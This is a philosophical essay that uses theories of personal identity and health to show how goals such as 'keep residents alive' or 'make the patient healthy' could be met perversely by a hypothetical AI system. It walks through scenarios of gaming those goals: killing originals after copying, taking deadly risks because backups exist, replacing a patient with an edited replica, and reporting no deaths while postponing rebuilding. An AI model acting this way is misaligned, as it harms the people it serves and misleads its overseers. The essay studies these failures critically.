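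Surgeons increasingly keep patients warmer and pump blood to the brain during the operation. *Cerebral Protection Strategies and Stroke in Surgery* reports that experts no longer recommend deep arrest without this blood flow for acute tears in the first part of the aorta. Even so, a rule for an AI system should not depend on which technique surgeons currently prefer.

Whether a patient under deep arrest breaks a ban on gaps depends on what the designers count as life. If life requires circulation, every such patient breaks it. If it requires electrical activity in the brain, the answer depends on a few degrees of body temperature, and one patient could break the ban while another having the same operation does not. A system that strictly enforced either version would refuse some people surgery that could save them.

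If the designers permitted gaps of up to 40 minutes, they would also permit a machine that scanned, destroyed and rebuilt a person in half an hour, and they would rule out any future operation that safely lasted two hours. The surgery differs from the machine in that the patient's heart and brain stay on the operating table throughout, and she recovers when they start working again. The history goal can capture this difference if K includes cooling, arrest and rewarming but excludes assembly from a record.

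Someone who accepts any reliable cause of psychological continuity could use the operation to argue the other way. While the patient's brain is silent, her memories survive only in its structure, and a good enough record would preserve that structure too. This is a fair point against the view that survival requires continuous mental activity, but it leaves open whether the structure has to stay in the same brain. The operation is also a difficulty for animalists who require circulation to continue. They could answer that cooling slows the patient's metabolism without ending it, so there is still a living animal during the operation, whereas the scanner leaves none.

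### Whether someone in storage is dead

A designer might try to avoid these problems by telling the system that no resident may die, as the law defines death. In the United States, the standard text is the Uniform Determination of Death Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states to adopt, developed it with medical and legal bodies in 1980. Bernat (2023) explains in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* that one of its aims was to make the determination of death more uniform across states. *Thinking Out Loud*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, quotes the Act's definition, under which a person is dead after "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem.

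The patient under circulatory arrest is alive by this definition because surgeons can restart her circulation. Whether a resident in storage is also alive by it depends on whether the restarted functions would be that resident's own.

On one reading, the functions belong to a particular body. The scanner has destroyed the resident's heart, lungs and brain, and building a replica does not make those organs work again, because the replica has new ones. She is therefore dead once the scanner has finished, whatever happens to her record.

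On another reading, the functions belong to the individual. If the replica would be the same individual, her circulation can resume, so its cessation is not irreversible and she is not dead. This reading therefore depends on the dispute about the traveller to Mars. It also makes death depend on equipment, because the resident would die when the system lost her record or the last assembler broke. Under this reading, a system instructed to avoid legal deaths could disassemble everyone in the town and still obey. The Act also requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, but medicine has no standard for examining a record. Designers who borrow the definition would have to specify the bodily reading themselves.

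The recent attempt to revise the Act raised a further difficulty, which is whether "permanent" should replace "irreversible". *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists this first among the questions before the drafting committee. People in this debate usually call a loss of function irreversible if nobody could undo it, and permanent if it will not reverse by itself and nobody will try to undo it. The Uniform Law Commission's June 2023 draft, *Determination of Death Act*, offered both wordings as options.

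The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* objected that the "permanent" version would let physicians declare people in a persistent coma dead. But the wording it quotes also requires permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the committee's work, wrote in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024) that the effort to revise the Act had paused by January 2024. OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) reported that one reason was a fear that states would end up with a hodgepodge of laws. A survey described by NYU Langone found medical organizations and patient advocacy groups deeply divided over how to change the Act.

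If the functions belong to the individual and the replica would be the same person, the word "permanent" means that whether a stored resident is dead now depends on whether the system will ever rebuild her. A system could postpone the rebuilding every year and keep reporting that nobody in the town had died, and no event would prove the report false as long as the records lasted.

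## Copied first, then killed

Parfit's traveller has been teleporting to Mars for several years, but this time he stays awake after pressing the green button. He complains to the attendant that the machine isn't working, then learns from a card that the New Scanner records a person's blueprint without destroying the brain or body. If he waits an hour, he can talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. A man in a white coat then tells him that the New Scanner seems to damage the heart. He will be quite healthy on Mars, but on Earth he must expect cardiac failure within a few days.

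Parfit calls this the branch-line case. The traveller, on the branch line, will die in a few days, while his replica, on the main line, has forty years ahead of him. The replica tries to console him over the intercom by saying that he loves the traveller's wife, will help to look after the children, and has all the drafts and intentions he needs to finish the traveller's book. The traveller finds this slightly comforting, but he will still lose consciousness for ever. When the traveller pinches himself, the replica on Mars feels nothing. Whatever we think of a replica with no living original, it is hard to believe that this replica is the traveller when the two of them can talk to each other.

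### An unbroken life in two bodies

The New Scanner removes the gap that made the first machine fail the unbroken-life goal. At every moment until T, someone alive matches the traveller. Only the traveller does until the replica wakes up, both men do for the next few days, and only the replica does after the heart attack. The plan would satisfy the goal just as well if the system shot the traveller as soon as the replica woke up.

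Suppose the town's system sends its engineer to Mars this way. There are now two engineers who need food, housing and medical care. Keeping one alive satisfies the system's goal as well as keeping both alive, so the system chooses the plan that uses fewer resources. It has no reason to treat the damaged heart of the engineer on Earth, since a healthy copy is already working on Mars, and no reason to repair the scanner for the next passenger.

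The likeness goal gives the same result. Under the headcount goal, her death does lower the score, because two people living at T count for more than one, but a baby born in the meantime would make up for it. The history goal is the only one under which her death is a failure that nobody else's existence can repair.

To repair the unbroken-life goal, a designer has to decide what happens to a person when one life becomes two, and philosophers have several incompatible answers to that question.

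### Guy Fawkes and the divided brain

Bernard Williams raised the problem in the 1950s by imagining a man who seems to have the mind of Guy Fawkes, the gunpowder plotter who died in 1606. Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) summarizes the argument. If psychological continuity is enough for identity, the man is Fawkes. But a second man could be continuous with Fawkes in the same way. The two men are different people, so they can't both be Fawkes, even though we have the same grounds for calling each of them Fawkes as we had for the first man alone. Williams held that we should assert an important judgment in one case and deny it in another only if our grounds differ in an important way. He concluded that the first man isn't Fawkes even if there is no second man, and that identity requires the same body.

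A system that followed Williams would identify people by their bodies, so it would record the traveller's heart attack as the traveller's death and treat the replica as someone new.

But bodies might branch too. *Parfit on Division* retells Parfit's best-known example as a story about identical triplets in a car crash. Albert's body is beyond saving, but his cerebral hemispheres still work. His brothers Berford and Clyde have ruined hemispheres but fairly healthy bodies. Surgeons put one of Albert's hemispheres into Berford's head and the other into Clyde's. Two patients wake up, each certain that he is Albert.

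*What Matters in Survival* points out that many people have survived a stroke or injury that impaired one hemisphere. So Albert would presumably survive if the surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. If they transplanted both halves successfully, it would be odd if the second success meant that he died. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Albert can't be just one of the two resulting patients either, because neither is a better candidate than the other.

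The remaining possibility is that Albert is both, with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit does not think this absurd. He imagines a student who can disconnect his hemispheres at will. Near the end of a maths exam, the student works on two calculations at once, one with each hand, then reunites his mind and writes out the better answer. We would say that one student did both calculations. But the halves of Albert's mind never reunite, and the two patients could live on opposite sides of the world and fail to recognize each other if they met. Parfit thinks it would be intolerable to deny that they are different people.

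Parfit therefore gives up the assumption that survival has to involve identity. He argues that nobody can be identical with two different people, yet Albert's relation to each patient contains everything that matters in survival, so identity cannot be what matters (Parfit 1993). A critic had claimed that this argument assumes that psychological continuity is what matters. Parfit replies that it needs only the judgment that a second successful transplant takes nothing away from the first.

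According to Parfit, Relation R is what matters, which is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. He compares someone who regards division as death to a man who is offered a drug that would double his years of life and thinks it would kill him. The only difference is that in division the extra years run at the same time.

### Whether Relation R reaches the dying man

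Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, applies this to the branch line. The traveller should say that his prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival", because he has all the connections to his replica that it is rational to care about. Parfit accepts the theory behind this claim but admits he would find the claim hard to believe. He adds that, if the claim is true, ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated.

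The claim is harder to defend on the branch line than in Albert's case. Albert's life stops where the two new lives begin, so each patient inherits all of it. The traveller goes on living after the scan, and the replica inherits nothing from the days that follow. In his 1971 paper, Parfit specifies that a chain of psychological continuity must run in one direction in time, so two branches are not continuous with each other. By that definition, the replica is continuous with the traveller as he was when he pressed the button, but not with the traveller as he is now, waiting for his heart to fail.

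Parfit could reply that losing a few days matters little. A patient who loses her memory of the week before a concussion has not died, and the traveller's loss is about the same size. However, the patient is still there, with the brain that went through the lost week. Parfit and his opponents disagree about whether this difference matters.

A system that followed Parfit would measure how much of each resident's mind carries on in someone living. Connectedness weakens over time even in ordinary lives, so a replica made from yesterday's scan would count for more than one made from a scan ten years old. The designers would also have to decide whether two continuers count for more than one. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks a similar question about minds running on computers, namely whether running the same life N times is about N times as valuable as running it once, or about equally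 valuable. Kent notes that scanning one brain and copying the result would probably cost less than scanning N brains. If repeated lives count in full, it would therefore be more efficient to copy one person many times.

The people who wrote the instruction also probably did not have Relation R in mind. In *A Response*, Parfit's replica is called Backup, and a judge gives him a life sentence for a crime that Parfit committed before the scan. Backup protests that he cannot deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed. Parfit expects most of us to think Backup is innocent simply because he isn't Parfit. If he is right, most people who ask a system to keep the residents alive have identity in mind. A system that measured Relation R would be following Parfit's correction of their instruction, and they might reject that correction if they heard it.

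### Two travellers all along

David Lewis tried to keep both Relation R and the common-sense belief in identity. On his account, a person is a series of short-lived stages, and two people can share stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, describes a division in which one person, C1, dies soon afterwards and the other, C2, lives for many years. Lewis counts them as two people from the start, although they shared one body and one mind until the division.

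In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replies that the wrong person survives. C1's early stages are connected to C2's old age, but C1 himself will be dead by then. Parfit also finds it strange to count an ordinary-looking person as two because of something that will happen to him later. It is like claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis answers that before the division C1 can't have a wish that is only about C1. The shared stage does the thinking for both people, so any wish it has belongs to both. The closest they can come to the ordinary wish to survive is a plural wish, which can be weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Only the weak wish comes true, and it does so for both of them. Lewis takes this as evidence that the strong wish isn't the one we care about, since C2 plainly does get what people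 want from survival.

In the engineer's case, a system using the weak wish would report success, while a system using the strong wish would report one death. Lewis's account also makes it hard to list the town's residents, because the number of people there today depends on how many copies the system makes later. If the score is the percentage of people who survive, the system can improve it by making more copies. Letting the engineer die on Earth gives a survival rate of 50% if the system has copied her once, and 90% if it has made nine copies. Penalizing the number of deaths would remove this incentive.

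Robert Nozick's closest-continuer view, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), does not imply that there were already two people before the copying. A later person is you if he continues you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. If two people tie, neither is you. While the traveller is alive on Earth, he is the closest continuer of the man who pressed the button, because he has the same brain as well as the same mind. The man on Mars is therefore someone else.

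This protects the traveller only while the system is checking. If the system compares the people alive at T with the person who pressed the button, it will choose the replica because the dead man is no longer a candidate. Killing the original would then be a way to make the replica count as him. A designer could instead apply the test daily, checking who best continues the person from the day before. The traveller would then be on the branch line from the first day, and nobody would take his place when he died.

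### A backup as a licence for risk

Lewis tests for the weak wish with a kind of survival insurance from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time. If you have a fatal accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis says that if this arrangement would more or less satisfy you, you mainly have the weak wish.

Even a resident who would be glad of the insurance might object to how the system would treat her once she had it. Let b be the benefit of some plan, p the chance that it kills her, L the penalty for losing her for good, and ρ the chance that a backup restores her. If restoring her costs nothing, the system accepts the plan when

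b > p(1 − ρ)L

Suppose the plan is to fly residents on a new kind of aircraft that saves each of them some time, with b = 1 and L = 10,000. Without backups, the system puts residents on the aircraft only if the risk of death is below 1 in 10,000. With a backup that works 99% of the time, the expected penalty for killing someone falls from 10,000 to 100, and the system accepts any risk below 1 in 100.

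If all 5,000 residents fly once a year and the risk is just under the limit, the expected number of deaths rises from 0.5 to 50 a year. Restoration fails after one in every hundred deaths, so the expected number of permanent losses is still 0.5 a year. By the system's measure, the town is exactly as safe as before, although about 500 people will have died in crashes over ten years.

If each replacement costs c, the condition becomes

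b > p[(1 − ρ)L + ρc]

With c at 100, the system would accept risks up to about 1 in 200. It would be more careful than before, but mostly to save on equipment.

If a system also penalizes lost memories, the age of the record matters too. The system would schedule the most dangerous flights for the morning after a scan, when a crash would erase almost no memories.

These figures fit the likeness goal, provided the system can replace anyone who dies before T. Under the unbroken-life goal, a living spare helps but a stored record doesn't. If each engineer has a 1% chance of dying in a given month, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both die that month is 1 in 10,000. The goal therefore gives the system a reason to keep a second engineer alive and to protect the first less carefully. Under the history goal, a replica does not count as a recovery, so ρ is effectively zero and the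 limit stays at 1 in 10,000.

None of this makes it wrong to keep backups. The traveller was right to find some consolation in his replica, and the engineer's family might feel the same. The problem is reducing the penalty for killing her because a backup exists. A designer could apply the full penalty of 10,000 to every death, whether or not a replica follows, and the system would be as cautious as it was before scanners existed.

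### Requiring that there be only one

Another repair is to make copying useless by adding a condition against branching. In the criteria of identity that Parfit sketched in 1971, two people at different times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and no contemporary of either is continuous with the other. A designer could add this condition to the likeness goal by changing "some x" to "exactly one x", so that a resident survives only if exactly one matching person is alive at T.

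Suppose the system has already made living spares of 300 residents. Only the other 4,700 now count as survivors. The system can raise its score to 5,000 by killing 300 people, one from each pair. The clause does not specify which member of each pair should die. If the originals are older or need more care, killing them and keeping the spares takes fewer resources.

The clause also lets anyone with a scanner end other people's survival. Someone who secretly copied every resident and kept the copies alive somewhere safe would reduce the score from 5,000 to zero without hurting anyone. The system would then have a strong reason to find and kill the copies. If it could not reach them, it would have no reason to treat the engineer's pneumonia, because by its measure she would be lost whether or not she recovered. It might also give in to someone who only threatened to make the copies.

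A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) has a short argument against such clauses. Transplanting both halves of someone's brain differs from transplanting one half only in that it produces an additional person very like her, and "more you-ish stuff around can't take you from survival to non-survival." A defender could answer that some facts about a person depend on other people. For example, a woman can stop being the tallest person in the room because someone taller walks in. Identity might depend on rivals in the same way, as it does on Nozick's view.

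This is a reasonable defence of the clause as a definition. Parfit can accept it too, because he denies that identity is what matters. On his view, a person who loses her identity by being copied has lost nothing important. But once the clause is part of a system's goal, the system will kill to satisfy it, which gives the clause all the importance that Parfit denied it.

Nozick's tie-breaking rule would solve part of the problem. Only the engineer in her kitchen has her original brain, so an enemy could not end her survival by scanning her to make a copy. But if a machine destroyed her and made two replicas, they would tie, and the system would gain by killing one of them.

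A more generous repair adds every replica to the list of people to protect as soon as the replica wakes up. The designer also has to require a different living match for each entry, because otherwise the engineer on Mars could satisfy the likeness goal for both. The system would then lose a point if it killed one of the two engineers, but it could regain the point by building a third.

### Whether the traveller's own wish settles it

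The man on Earth doesn't want to die, and someone could reasonably say that this settles the matter, however we count the people involved and whichever theory of identity is right. *The Tale Parfit Tells* (Read 2015) uses Christopher Priest's novel *The Prestige* and its film adaptation to challenge the moral Parfit draws from the branch-line case, that the traveller's approaching death shouldn't matter to him as long as his replica is unharmed. In the film, a machine duplicates a magician at each performance, and one of the two men drowns beneath the stage. The applause his double receives hardly seems to make up for his death.

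Parfit separates two kinds of concern people have about their futures. Derivative concern comes from caring about other things. The traveller wants to stay alive so he can finish his book and look after his family, and the replica can do both. Direct concern is the plain fear of pain and death. Parfit argues that this fear depends on a false belief in a further fact, and reports that convincing himself of this "for a while stuns" his direct concern. When he forgets the arguments, the belief comes back.

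Even if Parfit is right about the traveller's reasons for fear, it does not follow that anyone else may kill him. A system that killed everyone whose fear of death rested on bad philosophy would kill nearly everyone. The traveller's wish not to die is a reason not to kill him, whoever the man on Mars is.

Lewis's account also supports the objection. His argument that C1 cannot wish for C1's survival alone applies only before the division, when two people share one mind. Afterwards, the man on Earth has thoughts that belong to nobody else, so he can wish for his own survival, and the other man's forty years do not fulfil that wish.

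None of the four goals mentions anyone's wishes, so a goal can at most require what the traveller happens to wish for. The headcount goal counts him as one point, which anyone else could supply. The likeness and unbroken-life goals satisfy his derivative concerns, since somebody will write the book, but they do not distinguish his wish from the replica's. Both men think "let me live", in the same words and with the same feelings, so if the replica lives, the system has kept alive someone with that wish. Adding a term to the score for satisfied wishes would not fix this unless the term specified which wish belonged to which man.

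The history goal does specify this, because it follows the body of the man who is speaking. It therefore gives the traveller what he wants, though only by coincidence. If he had wanted to enter the old machine and travel to Mars by radio, the same goal would have led the system to stop him. (Whether a written rule can make his consent decisive comes later.)

Wishes would also have to count after the people who had them are gone. If the system loses points only for the unmet wishes of people now alive, it loses points throughout the traveller's last days, because he spends them wanting not to die. It could avoid this loss by killing him in the cubicle, before the attendant hands him the card.

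## A sick patient replaced by a healthy copy

Suppose a sixty-year-old teacher is in hospital with a tumour in her liver, and her doctor tells an AI system to "make the patient healthy". The system scans her without harming her, deletes the tumour from the scan and builds a new body from the edited version. During the night, it puts the new body in her bed and disposes of the old one. In the morning, a woman with the teacher's face and memories wakes up, and all her tests are clear.

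Suppose surgery had an 80% chance of curing the teacher and the machine works 99.9% of the time. A system scored only on whether the patient ends up healthy would prefer the machine, as long as the woman eating breakfast counts as the patient.

### Who the patient is

"The patient" could mean whoever is in the bed, just as "the mayor" can mean someone else after an election. On this reading, replacing the sick person with a healthy copy meets the goal, but so does any plan that ends with a healthy person in the bed. The system could move the sick person out and ask a healthy nurse to lie down there, which would take fewer resources than building a body.

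Designers might instead define the patient as whoever matches the medical record, with its name, blood group, fingerprints and DNA profile. That would rule out the nurse but not the replica. But the record also lists the tumour, so nobody could match all of it and be cured. The designers would have to separate the entries that identify the patient from those that describe her illness. They would also have to stop the system from editing the identifying entries to match the nurse.

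Finally, "the patient" could mean the particular living organism that had the tumour when the doctor spoke. On this reading the replacement fails, and the teacher is worse off than if the system had done nothing. Christopher Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, points out that if health is the absence of disease, "disease" has to include injuries and causes of death, because otherwise a dead person could count as perfectly healthy.

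In an ordinary hospital, all three readings refer to the same woman, so doctors don't have to choose between them. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, recalls a similar puzzle from the philosopher William James. Some campers walked around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept its stomach toward them, and the puzzle is whether they went around the squirrel. They had passed to the north, west, south and east of it, but not past its front, sides and back. Usually the two happen together, so past usage doesn't settle what to say when only one does. Past usage also doesn't settle what "the patient" means once a replica is possible, so the designers have to specify the organism if that is what they want.

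### Which differences count as a cure

Likeness can serve as the test for a survival goal because the system is supposed to keep people much as they are. But a cure requires a change, since the teacher would still have the tumour if she ended up exactly like her present self.

None of the four candidate goals matches the doctor's instruction. The headcount goal gives the teacher one point whether she is ill or well, so her tumour matters only if it would kill her before T. The likeness and unbroken-life goals may count against treatment, since a copy with the tumour resembles her more closely than she would after surgery. The history goal rules out the replacement but doesn't require treatment as long as her body is alive at T.

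A designer could adapt the likeness goal by adding a condition on health and loosening the match. Let D be the list of differences that count as cure. The goal then requires that, for the patient p, there is someone x living at T such that

healthy(x) and diff(p, x) ⊆ D

The condition requires x to be healthy and to differ from the patient only in ways listed in D. A replica can still satisfy this condition. The designers' choice of what to include in D determines only how much the replica may differ from the patient.

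The tumour clearly belongs on the list. But suppose the teacher has also been depressed since her son died two years ago. The system could build a replica that remembers her son and knows he is dead, but no longer feels hopeless. Or it could delete her memories of him, so that the replica has nobody to grieve for. Both replicas might score equally well on a mood questionnaire, and if deleting the memories is the simpler edit, the system will choose it.

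Measuring psychological continuity would not prevent this. Parfit's strong connectedness requires only half the usual number of direct connections, and a woman of sixty has a great many memories and intentions that don't involve her son. Limiting total change might make things worse, because it could rule out a good treatment for depression that alters her outlook on almost everything, yet allow the deletion, which leaves most of her outlook unchanged.

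The condition that x be healthy doesn't help either. A woman who never had a son isn't ill because she has no memories of one. The deletion takes something from the teacher, but it need not leave the resulting woman with any disease. The designers therefore have to exclude it from D themselves. (Whether a system could learn from examples which cures are acceptable comes later.)

### Health as present functioning

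The designers also have to define "healthy". Boorse defines it as functioning normally relative to a reference class, such as people of one sex in one age group. A part's normal function is its statistically typical contribution, in that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. An organism is healthy if each part is ready to perform its normal functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency. The teacher has a disease if the tumour makes her liver work less efficiently than is typical for women of about sixty.

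The definition doesn't depend on how a body was made, so the replica seems to easily count as healthy, but its reference class is unclear. The replica is a few hours old, and Boorse notes that infants have functions adults lack, such as enlarging the skeleton. The replica would be seriously ill compared with newborn girls, because it isn't growing, but healthy compared with women of sixty. If the system could choose the age group, it could build a copy with a weak heart and call it healthy by comparing it with women of ninety. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues against Boorse that empirical facts alone do not determine who is healthy, because the answer depends on which reference class we choose.

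Complete health is also a demanding standard. Boorse observes that some diseases are nearly universal, including atherosclerosis, minor lung inflammation and perhaps tooth decay. If the goal requires freedom from all disease, surgery on the tumour won't achieve it, but building a replica from a thoroughly edited record might. The system would then have a reason to replace almost everyone in the town. Boorse separates this standard from practical health, which is roughly the absence of treatable illness. Practical health would be a safer goal, though it becomes more demanding once the machine exists, because illnesses that no doctor could treat may now count as treatable.

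Another problem arises if the system rebuilds people in large numbers and gives them all the same slightly faulty kidneys. Faulty kidneys are then typical, so by a purely present-day standard nobody has kidney disease. In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson traces this objection to the philosopher Karen Neander, who pointed out that a dysfunction can spread through a whole population. Boorse later answered that what is typical must be judged over a period that includes some of the species' past, perhaps thousands of years. This is a good answer, but it makes his account partly historical. Boorse had once used imaginary lions that appear from nowhere to argue that functions don't need a history. As Garson notes, the distinctive parts of such lions would have no functions on the revised account, because the lions have no past over which anything could be typical.

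### Health as a matter of history

Hundertmark (2026), in *What Health Is*, bases the standard on history from the start. On his Blueprint View, an organism is in complete health exactly when it can do everything it could do in its design state at least as well. An organism is in its design state when every trait that has a standard of functionality is fully functional. A trait is fully functional when it has the dispositions for which it was selected and lacks any that would have prevented its selection. For example, a heart that pumps reliably but uses many times the usual amount of energy is not fully functional.

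We judge the teacher's health against what she could do if all her traits worked fully in the same surroundings. Other people's livers are evidence about hers but don't set the standard, so faulty kidneys are still faulty however many people have them. The view also counts voluntary sterilization as incomplete health, so a system aiming at complete health might give the replica of a sterilized woman working ovaries. Hundertmark adds a practical notion of health that covers only the abilities important to the organism, which would remove this reason for the change.

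The standard problem for accounts like this is Swampman, an example the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. Swampman walks home and seems to recognize Davidson's friends and write philosophy articles.

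Swampman's liver looks and works like Davidson's, but natural selection had no part in producing it. Millikan concludes that his organs function neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. She argues that even statistical norms don't apply to him. He is neither tall nor short, because he belongs to no biological group we could compare him to.

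Many people find this hard to accept, since a Swampman with a burst appendix plainly needs a surgeon. *Swampman goes to the doctor* explores the problem through two dialogues and suggests that evolutionary history is central to theories of disorder but less obviously relevant to everyday medicine. A defender of the history-based view could say that the surgeon should operate without calling the appendix diseased, since, as Boorse points out, doctors prescribe contraceptives without regarding fertility as a disease. But the comparison is awkward because fertility, unlike a burst appendix, isn't an immediate threat to life.

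Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the example. According to *Swampman*, a short online post, Bill Lycan wanted it removed from the literature because people's intuitions about it differ. In *What really lives in the swamp?*, Richmond (2023) defends it as an illustration of scientific reasoning.

Unlike Swampman's, the teacher's replica's likeness to a human being is no accident. Millikan holds that a species stays uniform largely because new genes are copies of old ones, and the machine did copy the teacher's genes. But she also accepts the biologists' view that a dog must be born of other dogs and not merely resemble them. Whether the replica belongs to the human species therefore depends on whether being built from a record counts as a kind of descent.

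If it does, the replica's organs have the usual functions, and removing the tumour makes it healthier. If it doesn't, the Blueprint View implies that the replica is in its design state whatever its condition. This is because the definition of the design state covers only traits that have a standard of functionality, and none of the replica's traits would have a standard to fall short of. A system that applied the definition literally could leave the tumour in the copy and report a complete cure. Hundertmark could avoid this by saying that such a body is neither healthy nor unhealthy, but then no replica would satisfy the instruction.

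Hundertmark also mentions intentional selection as one of the processes that might give traits their functions, but leaves open which of them count. A new coffee machine is normally in its design state because it does what its makers intended. If the same were true of replicas, the system would set the standard for its own work. If it left out the sense of smell to save effort, the replica would still be in perfect condition.

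Hundertmark accepts that a depressed person whose traits are all fully functional is healthy, and that improving her mood would be enhancement rather than treatment, but he doubts that such cases are common. Sadness and exhaustion may be functional responses to a severe loss, while insomnia and suicidal thoughts may be side effects that involve dysfunction. A system that followed his view might treat the depressed teacher's insomnia and leave her grief alone. *Swampman goes to the doctor* notes that many typical mental disorders seem to involve violations of rationality, which one might recognize without knowing someone's evolutionary past. But it suggests that we still need the idea of dysfunction, and therefore history, to distinguish pathological irrationality from normal irrationality.

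Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, because he has no past dealings with the things he seems to think about. If this applied to replicas, a replica couldn't believe that her life was hopeless, so copying would cure every case of depression. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which philosophers found a similar conclusion about Swampman wildly implausible. Such a conclusion would be even harder to defend for the teacher's replica, whose memories come from real events through the scan.

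### A new organ and a new body

A good goal must let surgeons replace the teacher's liver with a laboratory-grown organ of a kind no animal has ever had. It must also reject replacing her with an equally novel whole body as a way of curing her, even if that body wakes up wearing a wristband with her name on it.

The organ and the body may both work perfectly, and both came from a laboratory, so the two cases can't be told apart by how well the parts work or where they came from. A rule that every part must have an evolutionary past would prohibit the teacher's transplant.

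The new organ can have a function under some theories. Garson explains that on John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter's propensity theory, a trait's function is the benefit it tends to bring in the creature's natural habitat. If a new mutation protects a flour beetle from a pesticide, the resulting trait has a function as soon as it helps the beetle. But this works only because flour beetles have existed long enough to have a natural habitat. The new liver could likewise have a function because it is helping a member of an old species.

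The Blueprint View doesn't require the new liver to have a function of its own. Hundertmark allows that an organism can regain abilities despite a deviation from its design, as when blind people learn to find their way by hearing. The test is whether the teacher can again do what she could have done with a fully functional liver. The transplant restores an existing organism's lost abilities, whereas the new body restores nobody's abilities, because it was never ill.

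A cure therefore needs a single organism that is ill at first and well afterwards. The designers can require this by combining the history goal with the health condition. The teacher's living body at T must then be healthy and must have come from her present body by processes on the list K. If K includes organ transplants but not assembly from a record, the goal permits the new liver but not the new body. The combined goal still doesn't protect her memories of her son, because a drug that erased them would be permitted if K included its use.

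The entry for transplants also needs careful wording. The system could move one of the teacher's healthy kidneys into the new body, dispose of the rest of her, and report that she had received all her other organs by transplant in a single operation. To exclude this, the designers have to specify which body is the recipient and how much of the teacher the surgeons may replace.

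## A body replaced piece by piece

Limiting how much tissue surgeons may replace in one operation does not limit how much they may replace in a year. Suppose the permitted list K has an entry for repair, which lets the system swap up to 1% of a person's brain tissue for new tissue each day. The teacher has recovered from her tumour and gone home. Every night, while she sleeps, the system replaces a different 1% of her original brain tissue with matching new cells. She notices no change in the mornings. After 100 nights, none of her original brain is left.

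All four goals allow the nightly repairs. There is one living human being at T, she matches the teacher, and someone who matched the teacher was alive at every moment in between. The history goal excluded the replicas in the earlier cases, but it allows the repairs because her body each morning came from her body the evening before by a process on the list.

The trouble is that permitted steps add up. If permitted steps turn one body into a second, and the second into a third, then they have turned the first into the third. The designers need this property because ten years of eating and ageing is also a long chain of small changes, and without the property nobody could satisfy the goal for more than a day.

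The system also has a reason to do this to a healthy woman, because the history goal requires her body to be alive at T and young tissue is less likely to fail before then.

### From no replacement to total replacement

In a range of cases that Parfit calls the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some proportion of his cells with exact duplicates, all at once. The proportion runs from none to all, and replacing all of them amounts to teletransportation. If they replaced only 1%, the person who woke up would clearly be Parfit. If we think he would not survive the replacement of every cell, and that there is always a right answer about whether he survives, then somewhere in the range replacing just a few more cells would make the difference between his living and dying. Parfit finds that hard to believe. No experiment could locate the line either, since asking the person who woke up would tell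 us no more than asking a replica.

Someone could avoid drawing a line by holding that Parfit survives every operation in the range. Parfit's Combined Spectrum is meant to block this reply. The new cells are not exact duplicates, and the result resembles him less as the surgeons put in more of them. At the far end, they destroy his body and build a replica of Greta Garbo, who is clearly not Parfit. *Parfit's combined spectrum*, a set of class notes, explains that people who consider only bodily changes, or only psychological ones, tend to conclude that the person survives all the way along, a conclusion the combined range rules out. Parfit uses the case against Bernard Williams's claim that questions about identity must have determinate answers.

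Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range the question is empty, like the question about the revived club, because there is one course of events and more than one way to describe it. He compares it to asking whether he still has the same audio system after replacing half its components. We could settle such questions for legal purposes, for instance by ruling that a person continues to exist as long as surgeons replace less than half of his body, but he regards this as merely a decision.

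A designer can set a limit on how much of a person's body may be replaced. But if the rule allows anything under half and new tissue improves the score, the system will replace 49% of each person's body.

Some people believe there is a sharp line that nobody can find. There would have to be one if each of us were an indivisible soul, and Parfit grants that this view might have been true, though he sees no good evidence for it. Timothy Williamson and other philosophers defend sharp lines without appealing to souls. They hold that even a vague word like "heap" has an exact boundary that we cannot know, and "same person" could have one too. Parfit could reply that such a boundary would still be a fact about our words.

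A system would treat an unknown line as a risk. Suppose the designers think the line is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Replacing 30% of the teacher's brain at once would then have a 30% chance of killing her. But the risk of a hundred nightly swaps of 1% each depends on what the line measures. If it measures how much surgeons replace in one operation, the total risk is only 1%, because either the line is below 1% and the first swap kills her, or it is higher and none of them do. If it measures how much of her original brain remains, she is certain to have died by the hundredth night. The designers would have to choose between these readings without evidence.

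Another reply is that identity comes in degrees. Richard Swinburne suggested that, on Parfit's view, a pain felt after one of the middle operations would be partly Parfit's. Parfit agreed with Swinburne that we can't make sense of this, but denied that his view implied it. Physical and psychological connections can still hold to different degrees, so a system could score those instead. The score would again depend on the starting point, since the teacher scores 99% every morning compared with the day before but ends at zero compared with the first day.

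Parfit's test for strong connectedness requires at least half the usual connections over any day, so it works like a rate limit. A system that removed half of the teacher's remaining connections to her original self each day would stay just within this limit, but fewer than 1% of them would be left after a week. The woman on each day would still be strongly connected to the woman of the day before, so psychological continuity would hold throughout. This is one reason Parfit says that connectedness matters as well as continuity.

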